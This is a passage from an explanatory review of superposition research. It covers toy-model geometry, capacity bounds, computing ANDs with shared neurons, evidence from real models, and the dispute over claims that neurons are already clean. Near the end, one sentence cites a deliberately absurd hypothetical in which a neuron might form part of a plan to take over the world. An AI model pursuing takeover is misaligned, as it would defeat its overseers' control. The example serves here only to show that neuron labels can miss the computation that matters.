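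$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i (\|W_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average of $x_i^4$, the fourth moment. A larger $\kappa$ makes interference matter less relative to representing each feature at the right strength. At the optimum, a feature shares dimensions if

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1} < v_i < \lambda,$$

where the size of the budget determines $\lambda$. This range is empty unless $\kappa$ is above 3, its value for a Gaussian variable. Up to that point every feature gets a whole dimension or none.

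Sparsity raises the fourth moment, because a feature that is usually zero must take large values when active to keep a variance of 1. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and uniformly distributed around zero when active, its fourth moment is $\kappa = 1.8/p$, and sharing becomes possible when $p$ is below 60%. At $p = 1\%$, $\kappa$ is 180, and features get a share even if their importance is only about a ninetieth of $\lambda$.

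By this account, sparsity matters only through the fourth moment, so features that are always active but occasionally take extreme values should share dimensions too. However, the threshold of 3 and the geometry are both specific to this loss. Here, the features that share dimensions form one large group in which each overlaps with many others, whereas the ReLU model often forms small, separate groups. This difference affects interpretability because a suitable rotation of the axes would leave each neuron responding to only a few features if the groups are small, but no rotation does this for a large group.

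### What the decoder can recover

The toy models show which arrangements training produces, but not the maximum number of features that would fit with the best choice of directions. That maximum depends on $k$, the number of features active at once, and on the decoder, the procedure that reads the features back.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours as an illustration, with red, green and blue at the corners of the triangle above. Yellow, which is full red plus full green, gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so a ReLU readout returns yellow at half the proper strength. A decoder that searches for a mixture of at most two colours with the same activation recovers the input exactly. If all three colours may be present, no decoder can always recover the input, because different mixtures can produce the same activation. For example,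 a dark red at a third of full strength lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives the width that a single linear readout needs to recover any combination of up to $k$ active features out of $n$, with strengths between −1 and 1 and no error above $\varepsilon$. A random code is enough. The paper sets every coordinate of every direction to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. If $d$ is of order $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log n$, all the overlaps are very likely to be smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, so the combined interference from at most $k$ active features stays below $\varepsilon$. Under this formula, the width doubles when the number of features is squared, for example from a million to a trillion, and quadruples when the number active at once doubles.

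The same paper proves that any choice of directions needs a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$, so no other choice does much better. In $d$ dimensions, the matrix of dot products between every readout vector and every feature direction has rank at most $d$. A low-rank matrix with values near 1 on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere, and the same holds for every large enough subset of the features. Counting those entries shows that if $d$ is too small, some readout vector has large dot products with the directions of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these dot products have the same sign, and when the corresponding $k$ features are active together, their interference exceeds $\varepsilon$.

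Sparse optimisation needs far less width than a linear readout. It finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that this method recovers the features exactly at a width of order $k \log(n/k)$ if the code is suitable, as random codes usually are. For a million features with 100 active at once, ignoring constant factors, the two formulas give about 138,000 dimensions for the linear readout and 920 for sparse optimisation.

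The difference arises because a linear readout reads each feature separately, so its reading includes interference from the other active features. Sparse optimisation estimates all the features together and can attribute the interference to the features that cause it. A network's next layer can't carry out this optimisation in one step, so an activation may contain features that the layer can't immediately use but that a researcher who knew the directions could recover.

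### Nearly orthogonal is not enough

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, and this is a popular explanation of superposition. But near-orthogonality only limits the overlap between each pair of directions, and an activation is a sum of many directions, so small overlaps can add up. Suppose no two directions have a dot product above 0.05. If 20 other features are active at full strength, and each has a dot product of 0.05 with the feature you are reading, you will get a reading of 1 even when that feature is absent.

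A layer can also recover features whose directions are far from orthogonal. Let the direction for "cat" be $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "happy" be $(1, 1)$, 45 degrees away. The readout vector $(1, -1)$ recovers "cat" perfectly and $(0, 1)$ recovers "happy" perfectly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* extends this to exponentially many features whose directions are almost parallel. But if the directions and readout vectors must all have a length close to 1, the directions of different features have to be nearly orthogonal.

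These capacity results also require success on every combination of $k$ features, however unlikely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare this requirement with success on typical inputs, for features that are either on or off. They ask only whether the toy model's readout, $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, identifies the active features. For well-spread directions, it succeeds with high probability on random combinations of up to about $d/\log n$ active features, but it is guaranteed to succeed on every combination only up to about $\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 300 and 64 active features, again ignoring constant factors.

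The gap arises because overlaps add up in the worst case but largely cancel in a random combination. Each overlap in a well-spread code is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so $k$ of them add up to $k/\sqrt d$ when they all have the same sign, but only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ in a random combination. This also explains why the ReLU is so effective in the toy model, whose loss is an average over inputs, while the linear-readout paper finds that adding a bias and an activation function makes little difference to its worst-case bound.

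The "exponentially many" result holds for a fixed number $k$ of active features. If each feature is instead active on a fixed share $p$ of inputs, a network that represents more features also has more of them active. Then $k = pn$, and the width needed for sparse optimisation becomes $pn \log(1/p)$, so the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 22 features per dimension at $p = 1\%$ and 145 at $p = 0.1\%$.

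### Ten thousand features

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model at a scale where individual triangles and pentagons matter little. They used 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active on each input, and varied the width. In narrow models the features split into two groups, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. The model represented one group with directions of substantial length and gave the rest almost no length. There were always more represented features than dimensions. The represented group grew steadily with width until it included every feature, and the width at which this happened marks a continuous phase transition.

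Their explanation compares the error from dropping a feature with the error from keeping it. The error from dropping a feature is the same at any width. If the feature is kept, the error comes from interference, which grows with the average number of active features, $E$, and shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two errors balance at a width of order $E \log(n/E)$. This has the same form as the width for sparse optimisation, even though the model has only a ReLU readout, and it fits Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result for typical inputs.

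Above the critical width, the loss is inversely proportional to the width and grows roughly with the square of $E$. Below it, the loss comes mainly from dropped features, so it is proportional to $E$ and adding a little width reduces it less. When some features were more frequent than others, the rarest were the last to get a direction, which raised the critical width. But the overall loss was lower, because frequent features took up more room and had less interference. Guo and colleagues derived these results by treating interference as Gaussian noise. This approximation ignores the finer arrangement of the directions and overestimates how much noise passes through the ReLU.

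### Features that occur together

Most of these results assume that features are independent, but features in text are not. Elhage and colleagues had already tested simple correlations. Their models put features that occur together at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. When space was very short, the models merged these features into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

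Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same strength $f$, and both have the direction $1/\sqrt2$ in a single dimension. The activation is $\sqrt2 f$, so each reading is $f$, the correct value. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in realistic data. They trained the toy model's architecture to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, brought them back. Weight decay favours a code that relies on correlations because its total squared length is only about $d$. Filtering out interference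 requires a direction of about length 1 for every feature, which makes the total about $n$.

The months formed a circle in this model, as they do in word vectors and language models. No two months were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered them, explaining 98% of the variance. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

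The model used both context and filtering to reconstruct rarer words. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it explained more than half of the variance in real passages but almost none when the word appeared alone. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction, and the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages without it. An experimenter who tested the feature in isolation would conclude that the model had dropped it. By the lenient standard of explaining half the variance, the 800-dimensional model could reconstruct the 522 most frequent words with a linear readout and another 4,073 only with a non-linear one.

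Prieto and colleagues don't have a full theory of when a model uses correlations and when it filters out interference. But their results suggest that the regular shapes in the original toy model are a special case. Those shapes come from keeping interference small or negative, and in real text some positive interference is useful.

### Given features and a task of pure storage

The toy model's features are also specified in advance. Each coordinate of the input is a feature by definition, so the experimenters can check whether the model has recovered it. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and the capacity formulas can't supply one. They give the width a layer needs for given values of $n$ and $k$, both of which are unknown in practice.

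The toy model's other large assumption is that a layer has to reproduce its whole input. A layer in a real network can confuse two features without hurting the network's performance if no later layer has to distinguish them. Real layers also have to compute new features, which may take more dimensions than storing existing ones.

The task a network performs can shape its geometry even when the data has no correlations to exploit. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of large US cities to say in which direction one lies from the other, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities tended to occur together. The cities' vectors still contained a map, presumably because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to do the task. A linear probe trained on some of the vectors predicted the locations of held-out cities with 98% of the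 variance explained. Removing everything except the map coordinates lowered the network's accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates lowered it to 22%. A circle or a map inside a network can therefore come from the way features co-occur or from the computation they serve. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking the data for co-occurrence to distinguish the two, but doing so in a large model remains an open problem.

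## Can a network compute with overlapping features?

A network has to store features and also compute new ones in each layer from those the layer receives. For example, a language model that represents "this text is in French" and "this text is a recipe" may need a feature for French recipes. The new feature is a non-linear function of the old ones, so computing it takes neurons. If the old features overlap, interference between them introduces errors into the computation, and these errors are passed to the next layer.

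In an early example from 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input. This takes two ReLU neurons per input if each input has its own neurons. When inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons between them, and some neurons inhibited outputs that others had wrongly excited. Later theory mostly uses a simpler operation, the logical AND of two features that are each 0 or 1.

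### Every pair at once

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two binary features, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a layer can compute all these ANDs with far fewer neurons if only a few features are active at once.

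They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and give it a bias of −1, so it stays off unless at least two of its inputs are active. No neuron is dedicated to a particular pair. To read the AND of inputs A and B, a linear readout averages all the neurons that happen to be connected to both. Suppose there are four of these, and each is also connected to one other input:

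| Active inputs | Neuron A, B, C | Neuron A, B, D | Neuron A, B, E | Neuron A, B, F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are active but B is not, the first neuron still fires, and the readout is 0.25 instead of 0. When all three are active, C makes the readout too high. A cutoff at 0.5 still gives the right answer in every row.

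Let $q$ be the probability that a neuron is connected to a given input, $d$ the number of neurons and $k$ the number of active inputs. Two inputs A and B share about $q^2 d$ neurons. If A is active and B is not, each of the other $k-1$ active inputs raises the pair's reading by about $q$, so the false alarm averages $q(k-1)$. So $q$ must be small enough to keep false alarms low but large enough that every pair shares some neurons. For example, with 10,000 neurons for 499,500 pairs and $q = 5\%$, each pair shares about 25 neurons, and the false alarm averages 0.1 when three inputs are active.

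A few unlucky combinations would still give wrong results. To guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ for every pair on every sparse input, Hänni and colleagues set $q = \log^2 n/\sqrt d$ for $n$ inputs, which requires a width of order $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log^8 n$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer.

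So far each input has had its own coordinate. If the inputs overlap, the layer can first estimate each one with a dot product and then apply the same random wiring. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both. The estimates contain interference. For this case, the paper's theorem gives a width of about $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms, while its abstract gives a larger width of $n^{2/3}$.

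In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked how wide the stored vector must be if every AND has its own threshold unit, regardless of how many neurons that takes. For a million features with ten active, their leading-order formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions. Part of this range comes from the choice of threshold. Without interference, the two readings for a pair add up to 0, 1 or 2, so a threshold of 1.5 is midway between one active feature and two. Raising the threshold above 1.5 prevents more errors than it causes, because only 45 pairs have both features active, while about 10 million have exactly one.

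The network also needs more width to make the average number of errors tend to zero than to make an error-free result almost certain. If one feature's reading is unusually high, many of the ANDs it belongs to can fail together, so a rare bad case adds a lot to the average.

### Keeping errors from growing

A deep network must also stop errors from growing from layer to layer. A linear probe can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it even when the gap between the two groups is tiny. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way although no single MLP layer makes their AND separable. They therefore require the linear readout of each feature to be close to 0 or 1. Between the layers that compute ANDs, they insert correction layers that push each readout towards whichever value is nearer. A network of width $d$ can then imitate a logical circuit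 with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer and a great many layers, on all but a negligible share of sparse inputs.

If trained networks correct errors like this, they should mostly ignore a small change spread over many features, which resembles interference, and respond to a large change in one feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this by perturbing a language model's activations. It models the response as a function of

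$$\Big(\sum_i |c_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $c_i$ is the size of the perturbation along candidate feature $i$. Compare a perturbation of 1 along one feature with a perturbation of 0.1 along each of 100 features. If $p = 2$, the formula gives 1 for both. If $p = 4$, it gives 1 for the first and only 0.32 for the second. The experiments found $p$ above 2 for three kinds of candidate direction, and for one kind the result held in six models. This is indirect evidence, because it measures how a model responds without identifying the computation that produces the response.

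### Counting parameters

The parameters of the layer that computes every pair don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network with a fixed architecture whose parameters can be set to perform any task in a large family. They show that such a network can compute far fewer features than it could store.

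Take $N$ pairs of inputs, and let each task be to output their ANDs in a particular order. There are $N!$ orders. Two different tasks can't use the same parameters, since the network would then produce the same outputs for both. It therefore needs at least $N!$ different parameter settings, which takes

$$\log_2 (N!) \approx N \log_2 N$$

bits to specify. A fixed number of layers, each with a $d \times d$ weight matrix and a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of $d^2$ bits. So $N$ can be at most of order $d^2/\log d$. For example, a single matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights at 8 bits each holds 8 million bits, enough to specify an order for about 460,000 outputs. By contrast, the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, as long as the number active at once stays fixed.

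The bound keeps the same order even if the network may be wrong on, say, 10% of the inputs. Adler and Shavit show this by selecting a smaller family of tasks in which any two differ on more than 20% of the inputs, so no parameter setting can be acceptable for both. This family is still large enough to give the bound.

The argument places no limit on how many features a network can compute if it only has to carry out one task. If the outputs always come in the same order, the network needs no parameters to record the order. Hänni and colleagues' network can compute about $n^2/2$ ANDs with so few neurons, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because the task is fixed and the neuron count doesn't include the long list of readout vectors that pick out each pair.

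A trained language model also computes a single function. Adler and Shavit treat their bound as a limit on how far engineers can compress a model, but Shi and colleagues point out that this requires showing that the model's task meets the bound's assumptions. Much of the information a model stores, such as which musician plays which instrument, may well be as arbitrary as a random ordering. Where the information follows rules, a short description could cover many features.

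Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their bound, with about $\sqrt N \log N$ neurons for inputs with at most two active features. Where each input contributes to only a few outputs, they assign every output its own random set of neurons and route both of its inputs there. In the layer that computes every pair, each input has a random set instead, and the neurons shared by two inputs' sets compute their pair. Assigning neurons to outputs avoids using capacity on pairs that aren't needed. Adler and two colleagues later found this kind of routing in small networks trained to compute ANDs.

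### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

These constructions use hand-chosen weights, and a trained network may learn a different solution. The best-known attempt to find a trained network computing in superposition began with a model that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) built to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The model had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, which were rarely active and took values between −1 and 1.

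The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is active, its expected squared error is

$$\frac12 \int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \frac16,$$

so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network did better, apparently by spreading each function over several neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation", because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question.

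Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the architecture. The model stored its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and read them back along the same directions. Random directions overlap slightly, so each input leaked into the outputs for the others. To reach the intended target, the neurons had to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs, and their real task was

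$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the overlaps.

Without the mixing term $M$, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. A network that had already learned with $M$ lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. With random matrices in place of $M$, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and then shrank. Hand-built weights based on $M$ beat the obvious strategy too, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Most of these results also come from single training runs. Still, a network that was computing 100 ReLUs in superposition should have kept its advantage when only the ReLUs were left.

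Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and $M$ with it, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. It did the same with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

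A rough calculation suggests why the exponent in the loss matters. When one feature is active, a shared code leaks a little into the outputs for the others. Suppose the leak is 0.1 on each of 98 outputs. The squared errors total 0.98, about the same as the squared error from missing a feature of strength 1. The fourth powers total only 0.0098, while missing the feature still gives an error of 1. The storage models of Elhage and colleagues learned to share dimensions under squared error, but they had a ReLU and a bias after the readout to remove small leaks. This network's readout is linear, which may be why it needed a different loss.

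The code assigns each feature five to seven neurons, and a typical neuron is shared by about 11 features. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The network's largest output was then always the one for the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that uses the list of each feature's neurons and three adjustable numbers, which raised the loss by only 13%. By comparison, the strategy of ignoring half of the features had 28 times the trained network's loss.

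Hand-designed codes worked about as well as the learned one, provided the features' sets of neurons overlapped little. So it hardly matters which neurons a feature gets, much as in the random wiring of Hänni and colleagues. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code in a small network that identifies which inputs are active, but did not fully explain how the network works.

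### What training finds and what is there already

A network trained on the all-pairs task can learn a circuit very different from the sparse construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to output the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. In the resulting circuit, every neuron receives every input with one of two weights. Typically, about three-quarters of a neuron's weights are near 0.1 and the rest are near −0.25. The output layer computes each AND by adding the activations of neurons that give the two inputs the same weight and subtracting the activations of those that give them different weights.

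The networks spread each AND over all their neurons, even when they have enough to give each pair of inputs its own neuron. Scale may partly explain this. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula $\log^2 n/\sqrt d$ puts the share of connections at 67%, so the "sparse" construction is hardly sparse at this size.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer makes every AND readable without any training, if its weights are random and positive and negative values are equally likely. The readout follows the same rule as in the trained circuit, adding neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracting the others. With weights of 1 and −1, no bias and no other active inputs, the four kinds of neuron give:

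| Active inputs | Weights 1, 1 | Weights −1, −1 | Weights 1, −1 | Weights −1, 1 | Same-sign average minus opposite-sign average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other active inputs add noise, but this noise averages out over many neurons, so the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. Some of Newgas's networks seem to have relied on this averaging. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training sometimes left the first layer near its random starting weights and adjusted only the readout.

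A successful probe for an AND is therefore weak evidence that training built a circuit for it or that later layers use it. The same is true of "exactly one of A and B", which equals $A + B$ minus twice the AND, so a probe can read it whenever A, B and their AND are all readable. Researchers have found that probes can read such combinations of arbitrary concepts from language models, and Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could be why. They also urge the same caution about features found by sparse autoencoders.

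Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network can show whether training contributed anything, and steering along the probe's direction can show whether the network uses the AND. Many readable ANDs are probably unused. A wide enough random layer makes all 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features readable, but a next layer with a few thousand neurons could have a separate neuron for fewer than 1% of them.

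## Do trained networks really pack unrelated features together?

A network can store features in superposition and compute with them, but this doesn't show that language models or image classifiers do. Researchers first suspected superposition because of polysemantic neurons, such as one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain such neurons, but so would several other things. Since October 2026, researchers have also publicly disputed whether the neurons were as mixed as they looked.

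### Mixed neurons without packing

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in single neurons, from superposition, which is a claim about how many features a whole layer represents. People often treat the two as the same.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another along $(0.8, -0.6)$. The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the layer has a dimension for each. Yet both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own coordinate. This kind of mixing should be less common in an MLP's hidden layer, where the activation function favors aligning features with neurons.

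A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated features because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. One commenter imagined someone who doesn't know what entropy is studying a neuron that tracks it. The neuron responds when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the observer calls it polysemantic.

Random initialisation can lead one neuron to represent several unrelated features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) called this incidental polysemanticity and demonstrated it in a small autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. Each feature starts with random weights to all the neurons. Training to reproduce the input makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activations subtracts the same amount from every weight. The small weights shrink to zero, and each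 feature ends up on one neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest weight at the start. Two features can therefore end up on the same neuron.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair lands on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training drives one of them off. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output removes the interference and both can stay. That is the case about half the time, so the expected number of mixed neurons is roughly

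$$\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives 250 mixed neurons, and with 10,000 neurons there would still be 25. A mixed neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

### Evidence of overlap in real models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for superposition in how a language model's loss changes with its width. If a layer of width $d$ holds many more features than dimensions and spreads them out evenly, the squared dot product between two feature directions averages about $1/d$. If the loss comes mainly from this interference, it should fall in proportion to $1/d$. They fitted

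$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

to several families of language models, where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, and found $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. The prediction was 1. In practical terms, doubling the width should halve the part of the loss that depends on it, and the fitted exponent gives a fall of 47%.

This is a good match for such a simple argument, but the analysis covered only the output layer, where each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. Some of these vectors must overlap because there are far more tokens than dimensions. The result supports the idea that overlap reduces the model's accuracy, but it isn't evidence about whether neurons in the middle of the network each represent several unrelated features.

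To study the neurons themselves, researchers have applied probes limited to a few neurons at a time to language models. They found clear examples of neurons dedicated to one feature, and of features they could read only from a combination of neurons that each respond to several features. The probes don't show whether the next layer also uses those combinations.

In 2026, researchers also distilled a sparse transformer layer of 8,192 neurons into one of 1,024 by training the small layer to imitate the large one. With an eighth as many neurons, the small layer has to share the work among them or drop some of it. The result is some evidence for packing. However, the researchers imposed both the shortage of neurons and the features to imitate, and a network trained in the ordinary way might respond to a shortage by learning fewer, broader features.

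### Why good autoencoder scores prove little

For several years, the most persuasive evidence for superposition came from sparse autoencoders. They could extract many more directions than a layer had neurons, and people could usually describe what each direction responded to. But autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, also score well on the usual measures of interpretability.

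One possible explanation is that the text itself contains many sparse, overlapping features and a random network largely preserves them. For example, an entry that fires on one word is easy to describe even if the network hasn't learned to do anything with that word. Some entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the average scores don't show how many.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed the autoencoder instead of the network. In one of their baselines, the dictionary's directions started at random and could barely move during training. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When they used the directions as probes, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. When they used the directions to edit the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On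 artificial data with known features, autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

This isn't evidence against superposition, because a network could pack its features in a way that autoencoders fail to recover. But we can no longer infer that a network has a million features from a dictionary with a million describable entries, especially since autoencoders split a single curved feature into many entries.

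### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that the field misread its own founding examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped present those examples in 2020 and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. This interpretation also fits images that the original label doesn't cover. The neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

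The essay also revisits the circuit that Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of superposition to explain. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they thought this stored "car" in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. If this is correct, the original example lacked the later neurons that would have made the spreading useful to the network.

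Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. Based on the toy models of superposition, you would instead expect unrelated features to share neurons when a network has too few.

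Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training that are related to its existing ones, and then triggers related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the first and last triggers were unrelated. Another neuron fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. These triggers seemed arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words.

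### What counts as one job?

The essay attracted attention mainly for its figures on language models, which look like an enormous improvement on earlier ones.

| Model | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by the project's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

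The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures don't measure the same thing. Even when both figures are for GPT-2 XL, the 2026 one uses a different criterion and much better tools. Random error in a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty is about the criterion.

The audit of Qwen3-32B separately counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called poles. In the simplest superposition code, two features share one dimension with opposite signs. A neuron that encodes features this way has one feature per pole, so the audit would record two clean poles even if the features were unrelated. The same is true of the opposite-sign pairs that Lecomte and colleagues found. A figure of 90% for poles is therefore compatible with a fair amount of packing.

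Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing also depends on whether weak activations are counted and on how broadly "one thing" is defined, and treats the percentage only as a rough guide. For example, one neuron in the essay responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The worry is reasonable, since a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any collection of things. A useful control would mix the top examples from two randomly chosen neurons and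 measure how often labellers report one main job for the mixture.

Nanda also objects, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that even if every label were right, researchers might know only some of what each neuron does. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The logic is sound, because neurons act in combination and there are vastly more combinations than neurons, so a complete list of accurate labels could still leave out the computation that matters. Cammarata replies, in effect, that the more of the network researchers have explained, the fewer explanations will fit the rest.

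### Testing neurons by what they do

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. They judged a neuron mainly by its role in circuits, meaning what activates it and how its output affects later neurons, and only secondarily by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

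As a check on the descriptions, a second model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. AI agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

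Tigges and colleagues also report that the model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this more widely. In the same model, about 18% of the active neurons stay on once you count the shared expert, a block that processes every token and whose neurons the original test didn't switch off. Across 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, though these made up a smaller share of their neurons. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction might therefore have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is clean.

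Sparse activity also doesn't help us choose between the two accounts, because we would expect it if each neuron had a narrow function, and superposition works best when activity is sparse.

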